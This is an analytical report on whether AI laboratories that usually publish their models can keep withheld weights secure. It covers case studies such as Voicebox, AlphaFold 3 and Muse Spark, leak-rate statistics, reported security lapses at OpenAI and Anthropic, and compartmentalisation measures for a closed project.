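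### Voicebox

Meta announced Voicebox, a speech model, in June 2023, four months after it let approved researchers download LLaMA. Given a two-second recording of someone's voice, Voicebox could read any text aloud in that voice, which could help a fraudster impersonate them. It could also remove background noise or replace a misspoken word. Meta published a paper on the method and described a classifier that could recognise Voicebox's output, but it did not release the model or the code, citing the risk of misuse.

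Meta still has not announced a release of Voicebox's weights, which makes it the longest of the five cases at more than three years. There are no known leaks, and no outside group is known to have received a copy.

The Voicebox paper described the training task in enough detail for others to use it. The model learned to fill in missing stretches of speech from the transcript and the surrounding audio. It used flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into speech in a series of small steps. In October 2024, about 16 months after Meta's announcement, researchers led by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model that combines flow matching with the same kind of task. They released the weights for noncommercial use. F5-TTS differs from Voicebox in network design and training data, so it is better described as a descendant than as a copy.

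### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3 mainly for commercial reasons. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had been open since 2021, and biologists used it widely. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. When *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024, DeepMind kept the code and weights private and offered a free website instead. Researchers could run only a few predictions a day there, with a limited choice of molecules, and could not use the results commercially.

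Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's business. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 outside specialists, including some in biological security, but it did not give danger as the main reason for withholding the weights.

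More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter of protest, mostly because *Nature* had published the AlphaFold 3 paper when they could not check its results. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use. It put the code online on 11 November 2024, 187 days after publication. Since then it has given the weights to academics whose applications it approves, on condition that they do not pass them on.

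Competitors had already begun releasing similar models. The paper described the method in detail, and by the end of August the Chinese company Baidu had published HelixFold3, which imitates AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, followed on 9 September with Chai-1. In the start-up's own tests, Chai-1 correctly predicted how small molecules bind to proteins in 77 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. In November a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under a licence that also allows commercial use, so drug companies could use a similar model without asking DeepMind.

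AlphaFold 3 runs on a single data-centre processor, so its size would not deter leakers the way OPT-175B's probably did. Academic groups have had copies since November 2024, and there is no known public leak. But free substitutes are available, so a biologist with a copy has little to gain from posting it.

### Muse Spark's closed launch

In 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark closed, a general-purpose model that it regarded as one of its main products. The model came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a newer laboratory than FAIR. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company launched it on 8 April in its own app and website and gave selected users a private preview through an API. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

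Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk, according to the trade-news site Telecomlive. Meta's own documents partly support him. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that tests found elevated risks before the company added safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a mode in which several copies of the model reason in parallel, says that Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for the model without safeguards.

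A model can be safe enough to run on Meta's servers but too dangerous to publish. Meta attributed Muse Spark's refusals to filtering the training data, further training for safety, and guardrails in the system around the model. Someone who has the weights can leave out the guardrails and train away the refusals, so only the filtering is hard to reverse. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company therefore decides early whether it plans to use a model internally, offer it in a limited, controlled or closed form, or release it openly.

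A thief would escape the same two safeguards. If Meta was right that the original Muse Spark was too risky to publish, it also had to guard the file as if any stolen copy would amount to a public release.

### The release of version 1.2

Meta soon replaced the first model with version 1.1, released on 9 July, which again reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Version 1.2 came on 5 August, according to the web agency Tenten. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes version 1.2's weights as closed, with no way for customers to run the model on their own machines.

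Five days later Meta said it would open them. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg argued in a 6,500-word essay accompanying the plan that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. She suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* adds that Meta promised to open "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

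On the same day, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse. Muse Glimmer came with a permissive licence (Hugging Face, 2026). Distillation let Meta share some of Muse's abilities without releasing Muse itself.

Meta then released the large model's weights on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* confirms the date. Meta had kept the weights of version 1.2 closed for 71 days, and its plan to release them was public for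 66 of those. The public model has had additional safety training, so it may not be identical to the one that customers had used through the API since August.

By mid-October 2026, Meta had opened Muse Glimmer and a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The October announcement does not cover the original Muse Spark or version 1.1. Meta also kept its best model closed. Three days earlier, it had launched a stronger series, which it offers through its API and programming tool, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). *Muse Wonder* also mentions a Muse Spark 1.3. Meta thus gave away a model it had already surpassed, which cost it less commercially than opening its best one would have.

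A few outside companies probably had the weights before the public did. Seven hosting services, including Together AI and Groq, offered the model on the day of its release, and Meta had tuned it to run on Apple's desktop computers. Such preparation usually requires a copy of the weights. If these companies had one, they kept it private, but probably only for a short time, and they had a commercial interest in a smooth launch.

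No outsider is known to have reproduced Muse Spark. Meta said that its new methods matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. It attributed this to changes in network design, training and data selection, but described them only in general terms. Customers could still download strong open models from other companies. Nolan writes that those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

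### Safety or business?

Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more for Muse Spark. The test results in Meta's reports fit Wang's account, but a closed model also suited a company that had spent heavily on its new laboratory and wanted to sell access. When Meta changed course in August, it gave political and competitive arguments for openness. In October it said the additional safety training had produced strong safeguards and the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had criticised Meta for releasing its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its safety framework. For Muse Spark, Meta published a model card with detailed results and promised a full report.

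The reason for withholding a model affects how much harm it would do if it got out. DeepMind risked losing customers for Isomorphic if AlphaFold 3 got out, but the damage would have shrunk as competitors caught up. OpenAI wanted time to study GPT-2, so a leak in October 2019 would have done much less harm than one in February. But dangerous abilities do not go out of date, so a developer that fears biological weapons has to keep the model secure for years. Of the five models, only Voicebox has stayed entirely closed for that long.

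The table lists the five cases, with the time to a comparable model measured from the day the developer announced the withheld one.

| Model | Main reason | How long withheld | Outsiders with the weights | Known leak | First comparable public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Misuse | 264 days | Research partners | None | OpenGPT-2, after 189 days |
| Grover, largest version | Misuse | 111 days | Approved researchers | None | OpenGPT-2, after 85 days |
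| Voicebox | Misuse | Over three years, with no release announced | None known | None | F5-TTS, after about 16 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Mainly commercial | 187 days until academics could apply; still closed to the public | Approved academics since November 2024 | None | HelixFold3, after less than four months |
| Muse Spark | Biological risk, perhaps also commercial | 71 days for version 1.2; no release announced for the original | Probably hosting companies, shortly before release | None | No replica known |

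### How much five clean cases can prove

Five models without a known leak are only weak evidence that leaks are rare, because the sample is small. Suppose that each withheld model has the same chance q of leaking publicly, independently of the others. The chance that none of k models leaks is then (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for q gives the highest leak rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

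Five clean cases put an upper limit of about 45 percent on the true failure rate. If the rate were any higher, five clean cases in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. A sixth would lower the limit only to 39 percent. It would take 29 clean cases to bring the limit below 10 percent, and 59 to bring it below 5 percent. Open-leaning developers have withheld far fewer well-known models than that.

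The 45 percent figure is an upper limit on the leak rate, not an estimate of it. The real rate could be close to zero, or it could be 10 percent, which would still give a 59 percent chance of no leaks in five cases. The record is evidence against the claim that most such models leak, but only weak evidence against the claim that a third of them do.

The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes, because two of them involve Meta. Counting those two as one raises the ceiling to 53 percent.

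Counting years instead of models gives more weight to the models withheld longest. By mid-October 2026, the five models had been closed or gated for about 7.3 years in total, using the original Muse Spark and including AlphaFold 3's time under gated access. Since none leaked, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is about 0.41 leaks per model per year, equivalent to a 34 percent chance that a given model leaks within a year. Voicebox and AlphaFold 3 account for almost 80 percent of the 7.3 years, so the estimate is based mostly on a speech model and a biology tool, neither of which is much like a frontier language model.

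### Why the record may look better than it is

All these figures cover leaks that the public would hear about, not quiet theft. Suppose again that the public learns of one theft in five. Even if thieves had taken all five models, there is a 33 percent chance (0.8^5) that the public would know of none of the thefts. We therefore can't set a useful upper limit on the rate of espionage from five models with no known thefts.

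Demand for some of the models was low, partly because their developers supplied alternatives. OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2, the Grover team ran a public demonstration, and DeepMind's website gave biologists free predictions. In 2023, someone could also clone voices without needing Voicebox by paying a commercial service a few dollars. Such alternatives are a sensible way to protect a withheld model because they satisfy most people who might otherwise want a copy. But they work less well against a company or state that wants the full model, and they leave us with little idea how the laboratories would have coped with a determined thief.

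Two of the models were closed for less than nine months before their developers published them, and Muse Spark 1.2 was closed for little more than two months. An employee who objects to secrecy has little reason to risk their job by leaking a model that will be public within months, and a thief gains less by stealing it. Comparable models further shortened the period when a leak or theft was worthwhile, since anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could download one after August 2019.

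Size will protect future models from misuse after a leak less than it once did. Muse Spark Open has more than four times as many parameters as OPT-175B, yet Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Each parameter can take up no more than about ten bits to fit in that memory, so this must be a compressed copy. The computers are expensive, but plenty of enthusiasts and small firms could buy them. If someone leaked a closed model of that size today, many more people could use it than in the past.

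The list also tends to favour successes, because a search for models that organisations "kept closed" is likely to miss those that leaked early. Open-leaning companies restricted the weights of LLaMA and miqu, but both models leaked. If we add them and OPT-175B, which had no well-known leak, two of the eight models leaked, or 25 percent, with a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 60 percent.

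Outsiders held copies of LLaMA, miqu, OPT-175B, GPT-2, Grover and AlphaFold 3 while those models were restricted, and of these LLaMA and miqu leaked. Nobody outside Meta is known to have held Voicebox or the original Muse Spark, and neither has leaked. With so few cases this difference could be chance, but it fits the evidence that LLaMA and miqu leaked after their developers had sent them to other people.

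### Reproduction without the file

For four of the five models, outsiders published something comparable while the original weights were still closed or restricted, without needing to break into a server. The closest matches were to GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, which outsiders set out to match and roughly did. The resemblance was looser for Grover and Voicebox, where outsiders used the published code or training task to build a related model.

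Leahy had the same description of GPT-2 as Gokaslan and Cohen, but his model came out far worse, which shows that a paper does not guarantee success. Gokaslan and Cohen, who came later, also had working code that the Grover team had published for its own purposes. As more laboratories publish code for similar models, each withheld model becomes easier to rebuild, even if its own developer releases nothing further.

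OpenAI and DeepMind thus lost their exclusivity within months because of publication, not a security lapse. To stay ahead for longer, a developer would have had to withhold the method too, giving up the papers its researchers had joined to write.

Even a short delay can be useful. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 for months before the public had anything as capable, and Isomorphic had a head start of a few months over drug companies without access. People who rebuild a withheld model may also choose not to publish it, as Leahy did. But a developer cannot rely on that, because a single group that published would end the delay.

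Muse Spark is the exception to the pattern, for two possible reasons. Meta said little about how it had trained the model, so imitators could not follow its method. But cost may explain as much as secrecy does. Training a copy of GPT-2 took about $50,000, which two graduates could raise in cloud computing, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a model with 816 billion parameters. Those companies have their own designs and don't need to copy Muse Spark exactly to match it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That estimate is two years old, but if the gap is still about that size, a developer that withholds both its weights and its methods can expect someone to publish an equally capable model within about two years.

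## Do laboratories that publish little protect their models better?

The weaknesses of open-leaning laboratories are evidence against openness only if laboratories that keep their main models closed do better. OpenAI and Anthropic are a natural comparison, since both sell access to their best models without publishing the weights. Both have had security lapses since 2023. In these lapses, outsiders obtained design details and source code and used a restricted model, but they are not known to have taken the weights.

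### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Two people told the New York Times that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models (reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). OpenAI confirmed that it had told its board and employees about the incident and fixed the underlying problem (Vumetric, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

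The hacker therefore took algorithmic insights, not weights. Any large laboratory needs somewhere for its researchers to discuss their work, and a forum is useful because many people can read it. The same intrusion might have done less harm at a laboratory that publishes its methods, since more of the discussion would already be public.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. The public found out in July 2024, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper.

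### Anthropic's accidental disclosures

*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files from Anthropic's website system were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Some described Mythos, an unreleased model that the company considered its most capable yet. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to mark these. The company blamed human error and said the files did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure.

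Five days later Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. It had uploaded the original code to NPM, a site where developers share software, when it meant to upload only the finished program. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak covered about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had exposed an early version's code in a similar way in February 2025. The 2026 leak did not include the model's weights, so competitors could study how Anthropic directs its model to use other software but would still need a model of their own.

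In both accidents, as with Microsoft's exposed storage link, staff published more than they intended. Anthropic keeps its main models closed, but it still publishes blog posts, research and software, so it has release tools that can fail. However, staff at an open laboratory regularly upload weights to public sites, so a slip there is more likely to involve a weights file.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos

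In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Mythos. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted these companies to fix their own software before hackers could use a similar model. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one anonymous source and documents Bloomberg had seen.

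One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

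Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It had found no sign that the problem had spread to its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic's confirmation does not extend to every detail in Bloomberg's account. The reports describe people using Mythos, not copying the model file. If the reports are right, Anthropic could still end the intrusion by cutting off the group's access, which Meta could not do once the LLaMA torrent was circulating.

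David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor, not one of those companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was the group's success.

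The incident does show that a closed laboratory can have two of the four weaknesses critics attribute to open ones: many people have access to its model, and some of them work for other organisations. In this case the outsiders were contractors and corporate partners rather than academics.

### A break-in through business software

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into some of the company's internal systems. Anthropic invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays them for what they find. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in through other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and workplace messages on Slack, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not access its source code or model weights, and that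 its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

Inc. Russia, retelling a Washington Post article, says some of the Slack messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models, so the messages may have contained the same kind of information as OpenAI's forum. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software before turning to outside suppliers' products.

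Each company has an interest in its version of events. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the American government, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief at Cognition, another AI company, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its software suppliers better.

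The failed direct attack counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders rarely learn that anyone has tested a laboratory's defences. But none of the published accounts suggests that Cathedral was trying to take weights, so we cannot judge from the attack how well Anthropic guards them.

Suppliers can also expose the secrets of organisations with far more experience of secrecy. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the research group Palisade, gives the example of the American F-35 fighter. The government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft and did not make a habit of publishing its designs, but Chinese hackers stole many of its plans by breaking into less secure companies involved in the project and using that access to reach others.

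### Judgements of laboratory security

The known incidents include only the lapses that became public. Several people with inside knowledge or access to insiders have tried to judge the laboratories' defences more generally.

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, interviewed people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading developers for an inquiry coordinated with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers worked on their laptops in coffee shops, and that some ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. They also repeated a second-hand story about a laboratory's security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. This reasoning is poor because a thief can use a stolen model without showing it to anyone.

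To protect its sources, Gladstone did not say which laboratory had which problem, so nobody can use the interviews to compare open developers with closed ones. One founder said American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no example. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

The firm compared laboratories only by size. It said security was "far lower" at smaller laboratories than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. Many small laboratories that publish their models may therefore have weak security because they are small. A source close to congressional visitors also told The Washington Times that Google DeepMind seemed more concerned with research security than academics were. This somewhat supports the critics, since academics generally publish more freely than companies, but it is one person's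 impression.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI systems. After the 2023 intrusion, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He told the New York Times, The Star's source, that OpenAI had cited a leak of other information but that the real reason was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed many of his later claims about its work.

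Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2024 essay that thousands of people across the leading laboratories knew their most important secrets, and that the companies did very little vetting or compartmentalisation. He worried more about algorithmic insights than about existing weights, because a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not help China much without the techniques behind it. He also guessed that Google DeepMind had the best security of the leading laboratories because Google had long invested in it. DeepMind had published extensively for years, so if he was right, a company can publish widely and still be better protected than its more secretive rivals. But he had worked only at OpenAI, and the essay argued for a vast increase in security, so he had reason to stress the worst of what he had seen.

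RAND's five levels give such judgements a common scale. In February 2024 Ladish placed most laboratories between the second and third levels, though he called this an informed guess and said it probably varied a good deal by company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos incident in 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly the third level, where it says a developer can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. By February 2026 Anthropic already allowed only approved programs to run, which is a fourth-level measure, and it also limited how much data could leave its network.

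A rise from between levels two and three to about level three would be modest progress in two years, but different people made the two estimates, and neither estimate was published with a score for each company. Level three may also be too high. A developer at that level should be able to stop insiders, yet Linwei Ding copied documents from Google for almost a year, and strangers reportedly got into Mythos through a contractor's access. One explanation is that developers protect the weights better than documents and interfaces.

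Asking open and closed developers the same questions would give a better comparison. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, did this in late September 2026. He wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, asking about their defences and every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights. Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that the companies did not immediately comment and that there are few known cases of weight theft. If all five companies answered fully, their replies would be much better evidence than a list of incidents in the press, although the companies could report only the attempts they had noticed.

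### Zuckerberg's argument that closed models will be stolen anyway

If no company can keep a model from a determined state, the difference between open and closed developers may not matter much. Zuckerberg used this premise to argue for publishing in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, quoted by the blogger Hasnain. He was responding to the view that America should close its models to keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy, and that most technology companies are "far from operating in a way that would make this more difficult". He thought closing the models would not stop China and would only disadvantage America and its allies.

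Meta was publishing its best models at the time, so the argument suited its business, but Ladish, Aschenbrenner and *Closing the AI Security Gap* all agree with its premise that leading laboratories could not reliably stop a capable state. The thumb drive comparison is also fair, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on the largest thumb drives. But copying the weights onto a drive is considerably harder if the developer keeps them off laptops, as RAND recommends from its second security level up.

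Even if Zuckerberg was right about security, his argument does not help an open laboratory that wants to withhold a model. If a state can steal from every developer equally easily, openness makes no difference to the risk of theft and the critics are wrong to single it out, but the withheld model is still not secure. Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed partly because it was worried about biological risks. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, a hostile state could have stolen that model as easily as one from OpenAI.

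His argument also covers only one kind of attacker. Criminals might sell a stolen model to anyone who paid, and an activist might post it online, whereas a state would probably keep it for itself. So a laboratory that can stop criminals and activists, but not states, still prevents some of the worst outcomes, particularly if the model could help someone make a weapon. Differences between laboratories are also likely to matter most against these attackers, because good access control and monitoring can stop an ordinary criminal.

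Ladish thinks the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but at a high cost. They may spend millions of dollars finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and they risk losing it when they use it, because the victim may discover the attack and the software's maker may fix the flaw. They therefore have to choose their targets. A developer that makes theft more expensive might persuade a state to choose another target, or at least to wait until a model is worth the cost.

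### Why a count of incidents can mislead

Closed developers generally have more valuable models to steal. The best models have been closed for most of the time since 2023, so a skilled attacker will spend more effort on OpenAI or Anthropic than on a laboratory whose best models are free to download. But if an open laboratory withholds its most capable model, it may suddenly attract the same attackers without having had years to prepare.

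A developer with more to lose has more reason to pay for protection. In 2022 Anthropic had two part-time security staff, including Ladish. By February 2024, he said, it had a few dozen and planned to double that number soon. He guessed that stopping the most capable states would take about a third of a company's budget, and he doubted that any company would pay that much while its rivals did not. Meta could afford as large a security team as Anthropic's, but a university group or a small non-profit could not. If closed companies turned out to be more secure, their spending might explain it better than their secrecy.

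Suppose an open laboratory faces ten serious theft attempts a year and stops 80 percent of them, while a closed one faces 100 and stops 95 percent. The closed laboratory has better defences, but it suffers five losses and the open one suffers two. If the open laboratory reports both of its losses and the closed one reports only one, the closed laboratory will look safer to the public, but only because it left four losses unreported.

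Companies also differ in what they disclose, and some lapses are easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone who found Anthropic's draft files or source code could publicize them, whereas OpenAI's intrusion stayed private until two people talked about it. State attacks are even harder to count. Ladish argues that victims never detect most of them, citing leaked records from America's National Security Agency that list many targets whose breaches never became public. Anthropic's record in 2026 looks worse than OpenAI's in 2023, but that may be partly because so many of Anthropic's lapses were visible from outside.

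Models have also become more valuable to thieves. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology, according to The Star. Two years later Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what hackers might do with it. Incidents from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how well any laboratory would protect a model today.

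Comparing one company with itself avoids some of these problems. OpenAI published much of its research in 2019 and withheld GPT-2's largest version for 264 days without a known leak. By 2023 it published far less about its main models, and a hacker copied design details from its forum. But by then the company was also larger and much more famous, and its technology was worth far more, so the breach doesn't show that secrecy made OpenAI less secure. No weights are known to have leaked in either period, so nothing in OpenAI's history suggests that it had to stop publishing to keep them private.

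## Can one closed project be run inside an open laboratory?

A laboratory that wants to withhold one model could close off the project that produces it and let its other researchers publish as before. This is a form of compartmentalisation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights.

### Setting up the project

The laboratory first decides, before training, that it may withhold the model. Nobody knows at that point how capable the model will be, and the laboratory can't withdraw it once it is public, so the safest default is to treat it as closed until someone with the authority to do so decides to release it. The laboratory can still publish it in an afternoon after that decision.

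The laboratory then chooses a few servers to hold the weights. At the third level of its security scale, RAND recommends dedicated machines for storing weights. The project will probably need the weights for purposes such as training, research on the finished model and everyday use by staff. RAND treats each of these as a separate environment to protect, so securing the training servers alone is not enough.

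Next, the laboratory names each person who may copy the file, rather than a category such as "all research staff", which would grow with every new hire. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed sharply about how short this list should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Software that makes copying difficult eases this choice, because researchers who can run experiments without reading the file do not need to be on the list. The third level also includes approval by more than one person for sensitive operations, which can stop an administrator from exporting the file alone.

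The closed project needs storage and accounts separate from those the laboratory uses for public releases. Ideally, no account can both read the withheld weights and upload files to a public site. Someone who works on both open and closed projects will have to switch accounts, which is inconvenient but makes accidental releases less likely.

AI assistants for staff need the same separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files may show employees information they aren't permitted to see. A laboratory that lets one assistant search everything could unintentionally undo its other precautions.

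Members of the project will still want to write papers and give talks, so a reviewer has to check these first against a written list of what is secret. If the laboratory is withholding only the weights, the list need only cover the file itself, where it is stored and how the laboratory protects it. Most papers should pass within days. If the laboratory is also withholding the training method, the reviewer has to judge whether each result gives part of it away, which takes longer and causes more arguments. A deadline for the reviewer would help prevent the long delays reported at Google DeepMind.

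When people leave the project, their access should end that day, even if they stay at the laboratory. This is easy to forget where researchers move freely between projects and nobody treats a change of topic as a departure. The developer also needs to monitor copying throughout the project, since employees may take files long before they resign, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

The laboratory can then pay outsiders to try to steal the model. At the third level, RAND recommends a well-funded team of elite testers who can see the system's design and code and who also test what a disloyal employee could do.

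### Why deciding late costs more

If the laboratory follows its usual habits during training and decides to withhold the model only after seeing what it can do, many copies will already exist. Training software saves the unfinished model at intervals so that a crash does not waste the whole run, and the last few saves may be almost as good as the final version. Researchers may have copied the model to other servers for testing, engineers may have made compressed versions, and backup systems may have copied all of these.

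The developer now has to find every copy. RAND calls centralising copies a precondition for many other protections, and warns that one poorly protected copy can be enough for a thief even if security is otherwise comprehensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 20 stray copies and a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require about a 99.7 percent chance of finding each copy. If the laboratory had planned ahead and had only two stray copies, a search with the original 90 percent chance per copy would find both 81 percent of the time.

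Permissions also spread during a project. Colleagues get access to help with a problem and keep it afterwards, and automated programs run under accounts that nobody remembers creating. Removing these permissions can break software that people rely on, so its owners will ask for exceptions. People tend to resent losing access more than never having had it. Researchers who joined expecting to write a paper will feel cheated, whereas those who knew from the start that the model might stay closed could have chosen other work.

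The laboratory cannot take back knowledge that has already spread. If the team presents its training method at an open seminar in the first month and later decides to keep the method secret, it has to rely on everyone who attended not to share it.

Deciding early can also restrict models unnecessarily. If a laboratory trains ten models a year, restricts them all from the start and withholds only one, it will have restricted the other nine without needing to. It could reduce this problem by applying light measures to every large model, such as central storage, a list of who has access and a record of copying, and adding more burdensome ones when early tests suggest that it may withhold the model. But some advanced measures take years to build, and RAND advises developers who will need them soon to start on them while still completing the basic ones.

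### How the burden grows with the level of protection

A laboratory that also wants to keep its methods secret faces stricter rules. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a five-level scale for securing algorithmic insights. The levels correspond to RAND's five levels for weights, and the measures are in addition to suitable protection for the weights.

They illustrate the levels with an invented company. One team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. Without compartmentalisation, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. This is convenient, but anyone who breaks into her laptop or any of those employees' accounts can take the method.

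At level two, the company shares information informally on a need-to-know basis. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of the part she needs. This requires no special technology, but managers must be willing to say no. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a meaningful change from the open sharing common at many organisations, because staff now have to justify access rather than secrecy.

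Level three introduces formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. A member of the training team writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material before.

The company also runs an insider-threat programme at this level. It screens new employees in sensitive roles, randomly checks desks and devices, and monitors how staff use its systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to begin noticing the constraints on their work.

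At level four, two people have to approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary contains a hidden marker that would identify her if it leaked. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Staff who know its secrets need approval for international travel, and those who know the most sensitive ones must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices. By level five, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment, and an administrator has to relay her request.

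These rules make theft harder, but they can also keep researchers from noticing things in each other's work. A summary answers the question Chen asked, but if she had read the whole method, she might have noticed a problem or an opportunity nobody had asked about. Researchers at an open laboratory are used to finding such things by reading each other's work.

A laboratory that withholds only the weights can avoid much of this burden. Chen can read the method if the company is going to publish it anyway. The few people who can copy the weights would still need close monitoring, because RAND's scale for weights also includes an insider-threat programme from level three.

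### Are the benefits worth the cost?

The experts behind the 2026 scale agreed that protecting insights requires substantial compartmentalisation, and largely agreed on what levels one and two should include. They also agreed that strict measures harm productivity, collaboration and culture, but disagreed about whether the security benefits justify that harm in a particular organisation.

In 2024, RAND's experts had disagreed more widely about protecting weights at the highest levels. Some thought the level-three measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Their cost estimates also varied greatly. Neither study measured how much research a laboratory loses under each set of rules.

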